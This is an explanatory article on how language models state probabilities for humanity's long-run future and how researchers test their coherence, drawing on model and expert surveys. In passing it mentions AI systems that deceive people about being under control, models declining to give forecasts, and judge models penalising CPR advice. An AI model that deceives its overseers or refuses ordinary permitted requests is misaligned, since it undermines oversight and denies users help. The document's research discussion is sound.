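# Language models' probabilities for the long-run future: whether they form a coherent worldview, and how to check them

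## What a probability distribution over end states is

A large language model is an AI system that learns from a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing one word or word piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. When asked how likely an event is, a model will usually give a number, even for far-off outcomes such as human extinction, a permanent loss of human control over AI, or a future in which people everywhere live well. Each of these is an end state, a lasting condition that humanity could end up in. A probability distribution over end states divides 100 percent among a set of them chosen so that every possible future falls under exactly one.

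Researchers have begun to collect such numbers. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models about extinction or disempowerment and got a median answer of 10 percent. Nobody can check that answer against the outcome, because the question will not resolve soon and, if humans go extinct, nobody will be left to check. But researchers can test how consistent a model's probabilities are with one another and what changes them, then use the results to judge whether the probabilities reflect a coherent view of the future.

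### Five end states at 2100

In a made-up example, a user asks a model to judge the condition of humanity at the end of 2100 and offers five possibilities: (A) extinction, (B) survival with humans permanently disempowered, (C) a collapse of civilisation without recovery, (D) a world broadly like today's, and (E) lasting flourishing under human control.

These labels overlap and leave gaps. If civilisation collapses and machines run what is left, both B and C seem to fit. If people grow much richer under a permanent human dictatorship, no label fits well. The user therefore adds rules, under which a judge in 2100 goes through the questions below in order and stops at the first yes.

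| Step | Question | If yes | Model's answer (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Are all humans dead? | A | 5% |
| 2 | Has something that is not human taken control of humanity's future for good? | B | 10% |
| 3 | Has civilisation collapsed without recovering? | C | 5% |
| 4 | Do nearly all people live far better than today, under human control, in a way that looks set to last? | E | 35% |
| 5 | Anything else | D | 45% |

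The set is now a partition, meaning that exactly one of the outcomes must happen. The fixed order makes the outcomes exclusive, and the last row, D, makes them exhaustive. But D also includes the rich dictatorship and worlds somewhat poorer or more violent than the present one, so its 45 percent covers many worlds that are not "like today". "For good" and "set to last" refer to the time after 2100, so the judge would still have to forecast a little, and the rule has to be that the best evidence available in 2100 decides.

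The model's probabilities for outcomes A to E are 5, 10, 5, 45 and 35 percent, which add up to 100. Checking the total can catch arithmetic errors, but it rules out almost no opinion about the future. The prompt requires the model to divide 100 percent among the outcomes, and the model writes its numbers one at a time with the earlier ones in its context, so it can get the last by subtraction. There are 4,598,126 ways to split 100 percent among five outcomes in whole numbers, and all of them pass this check, including 20 percent on each outcome and 100 percent on extinction.

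It is harder to pass when the questions come one at a time, in fresh conversations, with no list in sight. The joint answer commits the model to 95 percent for human survival and to 15 percent for "A or B". It also fixes the probability that humans are disempowered, given that they survive:

$$P(B \mid \text{not } A) = \frac{P(B)}{1 - P(A)} = \frac{0.10}{0.95} \approx 0.105$$

A model that gives the list above and then answers 30 percent to this last question has contradicted itself, even though the list is coherent on its own.

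### What the numbers are

The five figures in the table are stated probabilities, the numbers a model writes when someone asks how likely something is. A model also assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) before it writes one, and a researcher with the right access can read these token probabilities directly. For example, the researcher could ask "Will humans be extinct by 2100, yes or no?" and look at the probability of "yes" as the next token. Nothing in the way these systems work forces the two kinds of probability to agree, so a model that writes "5 percent" when asked for a figure might give "yes" a token probability of 3 percent.

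A token probability is the chance that the model writes a particular token, which is easy to mistake for the chance of the event being discussed. Suppose the model is about to state the chance of extinction as a percentage, and assigns 60 percent to writing "5", 30 percent to writing "10" and 10 percent to writing "2". The 60 percent is the chance that it answers "5", not its estimate of the chance of extinction. A user who asks once will see one of the three figures, while averaging the answers from many attempts will give about 6.2 percent.

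So a reported figure depends on the elicitation, meaning the wording of the question, the answer format, the surrounding context and the number of repeats. The same holds for people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a large survey of AI researchers, found a median of 5 percent for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment through AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50 percent for nearly the same question among the audience of an event at Harvard. Much of the gap is probably due to the audience having chosen to attend. But the organisers also added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered ranges to tick instead of a blank to fill in, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each difference contributed.

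A set of stated probabilities is coherent if at least one probability distribution agrees with all of them. No distribution gives both 95 percent to survival and 10 percent to extinction, so anyone who states both is incoherent and open to a Dutch book, a set of bets at those odds that loses money whatever happens. Coherence depends only on how the probabilities relate to each other, so a model that gives flourishing a probability of 100 percent, and answers every linked question consistently with that, is coherent but may be badly wrong.

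A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 10 percent probability happen about 10 percent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Measuring calibration requires many events whose outcomes are already known, but only one of the end states in the partition will turn out to be true in 2100. Researchers can measure a model's calibration on elections or stock prices, but they then have to argue that the result also applies to its long-run forecasts.

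A credence is a degree of belief, as distinct from the number someone reports. A doctor may hold a credence of 40 percent that a patient will die but tell the family the risk is lower. Nobody doubts that the doctor has a belief, but whether a language model has one is disputed, and Kauk lists among the survey's limitations that "model outputs are not beliefs".

### A list and a worldview

Two models could write the same five numbers for very different reasons. Imagine that the first has something like a worldview, which here means a stable set of assumptions about how the future unfolds, from which answers to many different questions follow. One of its assumptions is an even chance that machines will outperform people at every task before 2100. It expects a different spread of outcomes in each case, and its overall answer is the average of the two rows (all figures invented, in percent):

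| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such machines arrive (50% likely) | 8 | 20 | 4 | 8 | 60 |
| They do not arrive (50% likely) | 2 | 0 | 6 | 82 | 10 |
| Overall | 5 | 10 | 5 | 45 | 35 |

The second model has only the bottom row, for example because those figures appeared in its training text. Both models answer the joint question identically. If someone then adds that the machines arrived in 2040, the first model should double its figure for disempowerment, from 10 to 20, cut "broadly like today's" from 45 to 8, and raise its figure for flourishing. A person would be unlikely to guess this combination of changes from the list alone. The second model has nothing from which to derive a new answer, so it may repeat the old one or produce new figures with no particular relation to it.

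A third model could have a worldview in which the arrival of such machines makes no difference to the outcome. Both of its rows would be 5, 10, 5, 45, 35, and leaving its answer unchanged would be consistent with that worldview. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't prove that a model lacks a worldview. Testing for one requires asking enough linked questions to find out what the model assumes, then checking whether its further answers follow from those assumptions.

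### How researchers divided the same kind of total

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has put a question of this form to machine learning researchers in four surveys since 2016. It asked them to suppose that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) defines this as the stage at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then divided 100 percent among five kinds of long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good" (for example, a rapid rise in flourishing) to "extremely bad" (for example, extinction).

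The 2022 survey drew 738 responses, some of them partial, from authors at two leading conferences, a response rate of 17 percent. Zhang and colleagues had put a similar though not identical question to such authors in 2019, and Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give the medians from that survey. In percent:

| Long-run impact | Median, 2019 | Median, 2022 | Mean, 2022 |
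|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20 | 10 | 24 |
| On balance good | 27 | 20 | 26 |
| More or less neutral | 16 | 15 | 18 |
| On balance bad | 10 | 10 | 17 |
| Extremely bad | 2 | 5 | 14 |
| Total | 75 | 60 | 99 |

The means add up to 100, apart from rounding, because each respondent's answers do and averaging preserves totals. Medians don't have to add up to 100. If three researchers are each certain of a different one of three outcomes, the median for every outcome is zero. The 2022 medians total only 60 because many respondents gave a given outcome a low probability while a minority gave it a very high one. So the best-known result of the series, the 5 percent median for "extremely bad", is part of a set of medians that is not a probability distribution.

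The medians hide wide disagreement. In 2022 a quarter of the respondents gave the worst outcome no chance, and 48 percent gave it at least 10 percent. Grace (2023), in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, found that the share of respondents who thought the worst outcome at least 50 percent likely had risen from 3 to 9 percent in six years, while the median stayed the same. The larger 2023 survey, with 2,704 answers to this question, again had a median of 5 percent for the worst outcome, but the mean had fallen to 9 percent. The 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors* also reports that 64 percent of respondents gave some probability to both extremes. The average distribution is coherent, but it blends many outlooks and need not match any one respondent's view. A model trained on the writings of such a group could end up with a similar blend.

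The invented model's 5 percent for extinction matches the researchers' 5 percent only by coincidence. The researchers assumed that the machines will exist, were given no end date, and graded outcomes by how good or bad they are. The invented partition does not assume that the machines will exist, stops at 2100, and sorts outcomes mostly by what happens. Permanent disempowerment, which has its own heading in the partition, could count as "extremely bad" or "on balance bad" in the survey, depending on how bad the respondent considers it. Grace guesses that much of the "extremely bad" share refers to disasters on the scale of extinction, since direct questions about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment produced median answers of 5 and 10 percent.

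### Three hypotheses about a model's answer

Suppose a real model gave the answer 5, 10, 5, 45, 35. It might have a stable theory of the future. Its training would have left it with assumptions about, for instance, the pace of AI progress and the resilience of institutions, and the five numbers would follow from those assumptions much as the bottom row of the invented table follows from the two above it. If so, the answer should stay about the same when the question is reworded, agree with the model's answers about dates and causes, and shift by a sensible amount when the evidence changes.

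The answer might instead repeat published estimates, of which there are many. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero, with Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99 percent. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collect group estimates, including median probabilities of extinction through AI by 2100 of 0.38 percent from superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) and 3 percent from AI experts. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the AI Impacts median for extinction or severe disempowerment as 10 percent in the December 2024 wave, up from 5 percent a year earlier.

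A match between a model's answer and a published figure is weak evidence of copying, because so many figures have been published that almost any round number up to 10 will match one. A better test is to ask about outcomes for which hardly anyone has published a number, such as collapse without recovery, and see whether the answers still fit the model's other answers. The survey medians offer another check because they add up to only 60. A model that repeated each of them would have to add 40 points elsewhere if its answers had to total 100.

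The numbers may also be a product of the prompt itself. Five blanks that must add up to 100 encourage round figures and a little probability for every outcome, and all five numbers in the invented answer are multiples of five. People's estimates also depend on how they are asked. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on the question format; those who first saw the odds of other rare events gave much lower estimates. In 2022 AI Impacts found a median of 5 percent for extinction or disempowerment through AI advances in general and 10 percent for the same disaster through a failure to control AI, even though the second is only one way for the first to happen. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was inconsistent, and AI Impacts acknowledged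 that the gap could be noise. The 2023 survey found the same medians, from 1,321 and 661 respondents, which makes noise a less likely explanation. If the prompt is producing a model's figures, they should change when someone reorders the outcomes, splits one of them in two or changes the answer format.

If a model's probability stays the same when the question is reworded, that probability is less likely to be an artefact of the wording. This doesn't show whether the model reasoned its way to the figure or memorised it, because a memorised figure can be just as stable. Asking linked questions and giving the model new evidence are better ways to find out.

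Each hypothesis can also be partly true of the same answer. The 5 percent for extinction might come from surveys, the round numbers from the format, and the split between D and E from real assumptions about progress. The line between having a theory and repeating estimates is also blurred, because a model's training text contains arguments as well as estimates. A student who took a figure from a textbook may still understand what would raise or lower it. So the origin of a number can't settle whether it reflects a worldview, and the answer may differ between end states. A model could have a worked-out view of extinction, which people have written a lot about, but little more than a guess about an unrecovered collapse.

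## What models say about existential risk, and where the numbers may come from

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers how probable it is that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The wording comes from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, so the models' answers can be compared with those of 1,321 researchers.

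### One question to 241 models

Kauk sent all requests through OpenRouter, a service that offers models from many developers. Each model had to give its best estimate as a number between 0 and 1, an interval that it was 90 percent confident contained the probability, the most likely main cause from a list of four, and a short explanation. The models had no web access. Many current models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can often choose how much. Kauk queried each model five times at each of these reasoning levels. Of the 3,330 requests, 3,220 produced a usable answer, and the requests cost about 35 dollars in total.

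The comparison with the researchers uses the average of each model's five answers at its default level (in percent, except the last row, which is in percentage points):

| | 241 models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0 | 5 |
| Mean | 10.2 | 16.2 |
| Middle 90 percent of answers | 3.5 to 15.8 | 0 to 70 |
| Standard deviation (typical distance from the mean) | 4.6 | 23.0 |

The typical model's figure is twice the typical researcher's, but the researchers' mean is higher because a minority of them gave very high answers, which hardly any model did. The clearest difference is that the researchers' answers vary far more than the models' do.

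### How much a single answer tells

A model picks its tokens partly at random, so its answer can vary between runs. Kauk measured the effect with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation among single answers that comes from lasting differences between models. The rest is variation from one run to the next. If $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between models and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between runs of the same model, then

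$$r = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

(Strictly, the units are models at a particular reasoning level.) For a single run the value was 0.54, so nearly half of the variation among single answers was noise. Averaging several runs cancels some of it, and the reliability of an average of $k$ runs follows from that of one. For five runs:

$$r_5 = \frac{5r}{1 + 4r} = \frac{5 \times 0.54}{1 + 4 \times 0.54} \approx 0.85$$

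By a rough calculation from these figures, a typical model's answers vary by about 4 percentage points from run to run. Someone who asks two chatbots once each, and gets 8 percent from one and 12 percent from the other, has therefore learned very little about which tends to give the higher estimate.

The intraclass correlation compares noise with the differences between models, so it can mislead when those differences are small. If every model averaged exactly 10 percent and individual runs differed from that by one point, the correlation would be zero even though each model was very steady. A value of 0.85 also doesn't show whether a different wording would produce the same figure, since all five runs used the same prompt on the same day.

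Noise also affects the comparison with people, because the models' standard deviation of 4.6 is for averages of five answers, whereas each researcher answered once. With one answer per model it would be closer to 6, again by rough calculation, and the researchers' answers would still be about four times as spread out, rather than five. But the 241 models are not independent judges, because many are successive versions from the same developer, and models from different developers learn from much of the same text.

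### What goes with a higher or lower answer

Kauk then looked for model characteristics associated with higher or lower estimates, and reported the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 10 percent corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. An odds ratio of 1.29 would multiply those odds by 1.29, raising the probability to about 12.5 percent. Each odds ratio below was estimated with the other characteristics held constant.

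| Comparison | Odds of the best estimate | Odds of the interval's upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the price | × 1.29 | × 1.49 |
| Release one year later | × 1.06 (no clear change) | × 1.21 |
| Chinese instead of US developer | × 1.25 | × 1.38 |
| No reasoning instead of medium | × 1.05 (no clear change) | × 0.93 |
| Maximum reasoning instead of medium | × 1.07 (no clear change) | × 1.14 |

Price has the firmest link with the estimate, which rises from 7.0 percent for a typical model that costs 3 cents per million input tokens to 13.2 percent for one that costs 16 dollars. More expensive models tend to be more capable, so Kauk suggests that models may be beginning to understand what they can do and partly basing their estimates on this. The data also fit more ordinary explanations, such as larger models having retained more of the specialist literature on AI risk. The question is also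 about systems that don't exist yet, so even perfect knowledge of its own abilities would give a model little information about them. Comparing the estimates with measured capabilities instead of prices would be a first step toward testing Kauk's suggestion.

Newer models' risk estimates are closer together than older models', but no higher. The standard deviation was 5.5 points among models released before March 5, 2026, and 3.4 among those released on or after that date. The evidence for a regional difference is weaker than the table suggests. When Kauk tested the three regions (the US, China and the rest) together, the differences in the best estimate fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the differences in the upper end of the interval were significant.

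The effect of reasoning is the most informative result about where the number comes from. Maximum reasoning raised the upper end of the interval by 2.7 percentage points but, on average, hardly changed the best estimate. If models worked out the probability when asked, more reasoning should at least sometimes change their estimate. They seem more likely to start with a figure and then consider how wrong it might be. This evidence is only suggestive, since a well-founded estimate might not change with more reasoning either.

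The models were nearly unanimous about the most likely cause. At default settings, 88 percent of answers named loss of control over AI and 10 percent named competitive pressure, while organisational failure and malicious use hardly appeared. The 88 percent is a share of answers, not a probability that loss of control would be the cause. Models can agree on the most likely cause and still be very uncertain about it, because a model that gave loss of control 40 percent of the risk and each of the other three causes 20 percent would name loss of control every time.

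### One event instead of a distribution

The same problem affects the main result. "Extinction or similar disempowerment through AI" is a single yes-or-no event that doesn't match any one of the five end states in the example. It combines extinction with disempowerment, leaves out extinction from other causes, and has no end date. It also leaves the remaining probability undivided, so two models could both answer 10 percent even if one expects nearly all of the other 90 percent to be lasting flourishing and the other expects mostly stagnation and collapse.

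No published study appears to have asked models to divide 100 percent among a full set of end states. Such a study would be affordable, judging by what Kauk spent, and its results could be compared with researchers' answers to a five-way question in the AI Impacts surveys. Until someone runs one, the evidence on models' answers covers only one part of the distribution.

Kauk also used a single English prompt. It repeated the question from the researchers' survey word for word but added descriptions of the four causes, with examples such as engineered pathogens, automated warfare and AI systems that deceive people about being under control. These descriptions might have raised the models' estimates or made them more alike. Running the prompt without them would show whether they did.

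### An average of what people have written

Kauk doubts that the 10 percent is an independent judgment and suggests that it reflects an average of human writing, shaped by how developers train their models to behave. But learning from text does not by itself produce averages. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token. Suppose a third of the texts it sees put the risk at 1 percent, a third at 10 and a third at 60. The best prediction then gives each figure a one-third chance of coming next. A model that had learned only this would answer 1, 10 or 60 when asked repeatedly, and almost never the mean, which is about 24.

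If each model in the study had drawn its five answers at random from the researchers' answers, the five-run averages would have had a standard deviation of about 10 points ($23.0 / \sqrt{5}$), more than twice the actual 4.6. The models' central answer, 10 percent, is also neither the researchers' mean nor their median. The models' training text on AI risk does not mirror the survey, because people who publish a figure are an unusual group and the press repeats some figures far more often than others. Even so, something must make the models' answers vary less than the opinions in that text.

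One obvious possible cause of the averaging is post-training, in which developers use examples and feedback to turn a predictor of text into an assistant. A researcher could test this by comparing an assistant with its base model, the version before post-training. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researcher would have them complete texts that lead up to a figure, such as an interview, a survey form or a forum post, and read the token probabilities of the possible numbers. If the base model's figures spread widely and the assistant's cluster near their centre, post-training caused the averaging. If the assistant's figures cluster somewhere else, post-training also shifted the answer. Kauk's data can't settle this because they cover only chat, instruction and reasoning models.

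A developer could also continue training several copies of one base model on texts about AI risk, with a different proportion of alarmed and dismissive authors for each copy. If the answers moved steadily with the proportion, that would support the idea that models average the opinions in their training text. It would also be a reason for caution about the number, because its quality would depend on how well informed those authors were. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts.

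### Remembered polls

A model might instead have picked up one particular figure. Kauk searched the explanations for words such as "survey", "poll", "expert", "researcher" and "forecaster", and found at least one in 18 percent of them. This is a loose measure of copying, because an explanation that mentions researchers may refer to their arguments rather than their numbers, and a model can repeat a poll without citing it. The prompt also asked for the number first, so the explanation may be an after-the-fact justification.

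One possible source is the survey's median of 10 percent for loss of control over AI, which is also the models' median. Among well-known people, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, at 10 to 20 percent, Elon Musk at around 20, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, at 10 to 25. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such numbers is "really just making a wild guess". If models are repeating figures like these, the narrow range of their answers is little evidence of how much anyone knows.

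Kauk proposes the most direct test, which is to withhold published estimates from training. A developer would train two models on the same text, except that one model's copy would leave out every passage that puts a number on the risk and keep the arguments. If both models answer about 10 percent, the figure doesn't depend on having read it. The filtering would be difficult because estimates also appear as "one in ten" or "Russian roulette odds". Training a capable model twice is also very expensive. A small model would be affordable, but its answers might be too erratic to compare.

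Adding estimates to a model's training data would be easier than removing them. A researcher could continue training two copies of an existing model on invented news reports of a survey, with a median of 2 percent in one copy's reports and 40 percent in the other's, and then ask both copies the original question. This would measure how easily a published figure can change the answer, but not where the current answer came from.

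In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the question about loss of control oddly got twice the median of the question about AI advances in general. A model that consistently gave the same pattern would probably be recalling the survey, since there is no good reason to arrive at it independently. The survey also had a third version, which limited the general question to the next 100 years.

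Telling models to ignore the polls is much weaker, because an instruction can't remove what a model has learned. Opper, an AI vendor, instructed 49 models to build a mathematical model of the risk without using anyone's existing estimate, and reports a median of 21 percent. The probabilities used in those calculations may still come from things people have published. The median is about twice the figure in Kauk's study, but the task was different and the event was broader, including catastrophes short of extinction.

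Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate* includes a case where other people's figures may have influenced a model's estimate. Kimi K2.5 lowered its estimate from 25 percent to 10 percent after reading the other models' contributions. It accepted an argument that isolated groups of people would probably survive an enormous disaster, and it also cited expert surveys that two of the other models had mentioned. We can't tell from one informal example how much the argument and the surveys each contributed to the change.

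### Developers' rules

Developers also write rules for how their assistants should talk. The best-known set is OpenAI's Model Spec, which *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents as a public framework for how the company's models should behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) includes a rule headed "Be rationally optimistic", under which the assistant should be generally hopeful and draw inspiration from how progress and technology have created more opportunities and abundance. A model that applied this rule to the future of AI might give lower probabilities for disaster and higher ones for flourishing.

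The rule does not mention the future of AI, though, and it warns against sugar-coating. Its example is a conversation with someone who wants to get better at drawing faces. *SpecEval* (2025), by Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, tests whether models obey such documents and uses the same rule as an illustration. In its example, GPT-4.1 broke the rule by being too optimistic, making unrealistic promises to a student who had failed an exam. Another part of the Model Spec asks the assistant to show values in line with OpenAI's goal that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity, which is not a forecast that it will.

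OpenAI's guidance on uncertainty could affect the numbers more directly. Under it, the assistant should not give a percentage for its uncertainty unless asked, and should use round numbers for quantities it is unsure about. A habit of rounding would help explain a median of exactly 10.0, although Kauk's prompt worked against rounding by inviting as many decimal places as necessary. The raw answers are public, so anyone can count how many are exactly 0.05 or 0.10.

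Models also don't always follow the rules their developers write for them. Ahmed and colleagues wrote test prompts for each rule and had a model from the same developer judge the replies. Anthropic's models followed their developer's rules in about 82 percent of cases, OpenAI's in 76 percent and Google's in 64 percent. These rates don't show how often models follow the rules in everyday use, because the prompts deliberately included hard cases and the judges made mistakes. For instance, the judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, because OpenAI's rule on imminent harm called for disclaimers and generic advice.

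Training may shape the answer even if no written rule covers AI risk. An assistant that has learned to sound neither alarmist nor dismissive could settle on 10 percent because the figure fits that tone. One contributor to Opper's debate defends the figure as conveying how serious the threat is "without slipping into unsupported fatalism". This reason concerns tone and gives no evidence that the probability is 10 percent rather than 3 or 30.

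To test whether a rule affects a model's probability, a researcher could first ask Kauk's question with the rule in front of it, then with an opposite rule, then with none. This would show whether such an instruction can change the model's probability at all. Testing whether the rule did so during training is harder and would require two assistants built from the same base model, one trained with the rule and one without. Comparing the base model with the finished assistant would not be enough, because post-training changes many things at once, and neither would finding similar answers among one developer's models, since they usually share training text as well as rules.

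### Drawing out a prior with chains of guesses

In 2024 the effect of such training was easier to see, because models often declined to answer. When Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4 when superhuman AI would arrive, its replies usually began with an apology and, if they gave dates at all, gave a range as wide as 2040 to 2100. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) describes a method that avoids this problem by never asking for the forecast directly. The method aims to recover the model's prior, meaning the probabilities it assigns before it is given any particular evidence.

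The method comes from psychology, and Zhu and Griffiths illustrate it with lifespans. The researcher tells the model that a man is, say, 40 years old and asks what age he will reach. If the model answers 78, a computer picks a random age between 1 and 78, perhaps 23, and the researcher asks about a man of that age in a new conversation. The new answer sets the range for the next random age, and so on. Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 such chains of 12 rounds each and treated the final answers as a sample from GPT-4's prior.

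To see why this can work, let $h$ be the unknown quantity (the lifespan) and $d$ the evidence (the present age). A Bayesian reasoner who sees $d$ has updated probabilities

$$p(h \mid d) \propto p(d \mid h)\,p(h)$$

If $h$ follows the prior $p(h)$ and the computer draws $d$ from $p(d \mid h)$, the pair follows the joint distribution $p(h, d)$. If the model is then given only $d$ and draws a new $h$ from $p(h \mid d)$, the new pair follows the same joint distribution, so the new $h$ also follows the prior. Once the chain reaches the prior, it stays there, and under fairly mild conditions it gets there from any reasonable starting point. This holds only if the model's answers are random draws from its updated probabilities, and if the model updates using the same $p(d \mid h)$ as the computer.

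Zhu and Griffiths applied the method to AI timelines. They asked GPT-4 when AI might surpass humans in all areas if it reached human-level intelligence by a given year, then drew a new year at random between 2024 and the answer, and asked again. The median of the final answers was 2042, close to the 2047 in the 2023 survey of researchers. They also obtained 2045 for zero carbon emissions and 2050 for a colony on Mars. These results are dates for intermediate developments rather than probabilities for an end state.

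It is doubtful that 2042 is GPT-4's prior for the arrival of superhuman AI. Imagine a model with no view about the date at all, which always adds $c$ years to whatever year appears in the question. If its last answer was $x$ years after 2024, the next random year is on average $x/2$ years after 2024, and its next answer is on average $x/2 + c$. The chain settles where these are equal:

$$x = \frac{x}{2} + c \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = 2c$$

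The median is slightly lower, at about $1.9c$. With a fixed gap of nine and a half years, the chain would therefore end at a median of 2042, from any starting year. We can't tell from the published median alone whether GPT-4 had expectations about the date or only about the time between human-level and superhuman AI. The individual answers would help, because a model with real expectations about the date should add fewer years when the year in the question is already late by those expectations.

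Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, found a related failure in the coin-toss version of the method. In each round, the model is given the number of heads in 10 tosses and predicts the number in 100 more, and the computer then simulates 10 new tosses at the predicted rate. GPT-4's chains had ended close to all heads or all tails, which looked like a prior that coins are heavily biased. But a model that only repeats the proportion it is given, answering 30 out of 100 after 3 out of 10, would end up in the same place. Its proportion drifts at random until a round comes up all heads or all tails, after which it can't change, so the procedure itself produces a "false prior".

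Cui and Yu's remedy is to start the chains from different values. If a model has a true prior, all its chains should converge to it, whereas the model that repeats proportions ends at all heads more often when it starts with more heads. GPT-4o mini's chains depended on their starting values in this way, but those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku settled around fair coins regardless of where they started. On lifespans, every model tested converged to similar answers from different starts, so the same model can pass on one subject and fail on another. Cui and Yu did not test AI timelines. The model that always adds a fixed number of years would pass their check because its starting point has no lasting effect, and they acknowledge that such exceptions are possible in principle.

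Another safeguard is to compare the prior a model gives when prompted with the prior implied by its predictions. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes a way to do this for statistical prediction tasks. The method finds the implied prior by working out which assumptions would produce the model's predictions for many different inputs.

Extending the chains to end states would take a different kind of evidence, such as descriptions of the world in 2050. A researcher might give the model one description, ask which end state it leads to, generate a new description of 2050 that fits the answer, and ask again. A computer can simulate coin tosses because everyone agrees how they behave, but nobody knows how often a world on its way to extinction looks peaceful in 2050. The researcher would therefore have to let the model write the new descriptions too, and the chain would have a clear meaning only if those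 descriptions were consistent with the model's forecasts from them.

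## How wording and the grouping of outcomes change the answer

An invariance test checks whether a model's probability of human extinction depends on how the question is worded. A researcher describes the same event in two ways, such as "no human is alive at the end of 2100" and "humanity has died out by the end of 2100", and compares the probabilities, which should be equal. Both descriptions must refer to the same event. "Will AI cause human extinction by 2100?" excludes extinction from asteroids and pandemics, so a model that gives it a lower probability than extinction from any cause is consistent.

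### Telling noise from a shift

Because a model's answers vary from run to run, two wordings will usually get different figures whether or not the wording matters. If single answers vary by $\sigma$ points, and the researcher averages $k$ answers for each wording, noise alone produces a typical gap of

$$\sigma\sqrt{2/k}$$

If repeated answers to the same wording vary by about 4 points, as was typical in Kauk's data, two wordings tried once each would typically differ by 5.7 points even if wording had no effect. Averaging five answers per wording reduces that gap to 2.5 points, and reducing it to 1 point takes 32. Someone who tries each wording a few times can therefore easily miss a shift of 2 points, which is large if the answer is 5 percent.

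Linked questions need a similar safeguard, called a noise floor. This is the amount of inconsistency that a coherent model would show just because its answers vary. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, estimated one by asking everything twice. Suppose a model gives permanent disempowerment 0.15 and its absence 0.90, then 0.17 and 0.89 on a second run. The totals are 1.05 and 1.06, when both should be 1. A lasting tendency to answer too high affects both runs, so subtracting one from the other cancels it and leaves the noise:

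$$\frac{|(0.15-0.17)+(0.90-0.89)|}{\sqrt{2}} = \frac{0.01}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.007$$

The $\sqrt{2}$ is there because the difference between two noisy totals varies $\sqrt{2}$ times as much as a single total. One pair gives only a very rough estimate, so Li and colleagues averaged over 480 pairs.

They applied this to Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that answers questions with a probability instead of text. Its probabilities for a statement and its negation should add up to 1, but the sum was off by 0.064 on average, about five times the noise floor of 0.013. Averaging the two runs only reduced this error to 0.063, as one would expect if most of it is a consistent shift rather than random noise.

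A noise floor measured from repeated answers applies only to questions with similar probabilities. Zhu and Griffiths, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), found that when older models such as GPT-4 were asked the same question repeatedly, their answers varied most near the middle of the probability scale and least near its ends. A floor measured on questions with answers near 50% would therefore be too high for a question about extinction if the model's answers to it are near zero.

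### Checks that need no known outcome

Li and colleagues used 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. In 100 of them, the model decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the other 60, it decides whether passages from a medical study support the answer yes, support the answer no or leave the matter open. For each label, Li and colleagues asked whether the label applies, whether it does not apply, and whether one of the other two applies. They also asked one multiple-choice question, for a total of ten questions per item.

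Whatever the correct label is, the ten answers must be related in ways set by probability theory, and the same relations hold for end states. The table gives the average size of each error. The figures for Qwen3.8-27B, an openly available language model, come from the probabilities it gives to the tokens "yes" and "no" or, for multiple-choice questions, to the option letters.

| What should hold | Example with the five end states | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B |
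|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its complement add up to 1 | "extinct" and "not extinct" | 0.064 | 0.293 |
| Exclusive outcomes that cover everything add up to 1 | A, B, C, D and E | 0.141 | 0.319 |
| "A or B" equals A plus B | "extinct or disempowered" | 0.138 | 0.158 |
| Two descriptions of a complement agree | "not extinct" and "B, C, D or E" | 0.060 | 0.106 |
| A separate question agrees with multiple choice | "extinct?" and the full list | 0.091 | 0.131 |

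A model should also never give an outcome a higher probability than a broader event that includes it. Jev broke this rule by more than 0.05 in 8.4 percent of checks, and Qwen3.8-27B in 14.5 percent.

Jev usually gives single labels too high a probability. Its average was 0.380, although each label applies one time in three on average. Its three answers therefore added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. The error for a statement and its negation is smaller because that total includes the excess once instead of three times. With five end states, the total would include it five times and come to roughly 1.2.

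The token probabilities of Qwen3.8-27B err the other way. The model favoured "no" for both a statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs, and the probabilities of its three labels added up to only 0.71. When Li and colleagues had the same model write out its probabilities, the average error for negations fell to 0.122 and the totals became slightly too high. A coherence result therefore describes a model together with an elicitation method, because the same model can err in opposite directions under two methods.

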